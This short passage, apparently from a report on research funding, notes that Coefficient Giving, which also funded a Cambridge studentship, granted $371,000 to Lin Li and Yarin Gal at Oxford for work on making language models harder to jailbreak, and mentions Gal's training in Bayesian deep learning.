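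Coefficient Giving, which funded the Cambridge studentship, also gave $371,000 to Lin Li and Gal at Oxford for research on making language models harder to jailbreak, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*. Gal learned Bayesian deep learning in Cambridge and now runs a research group in Oxford.
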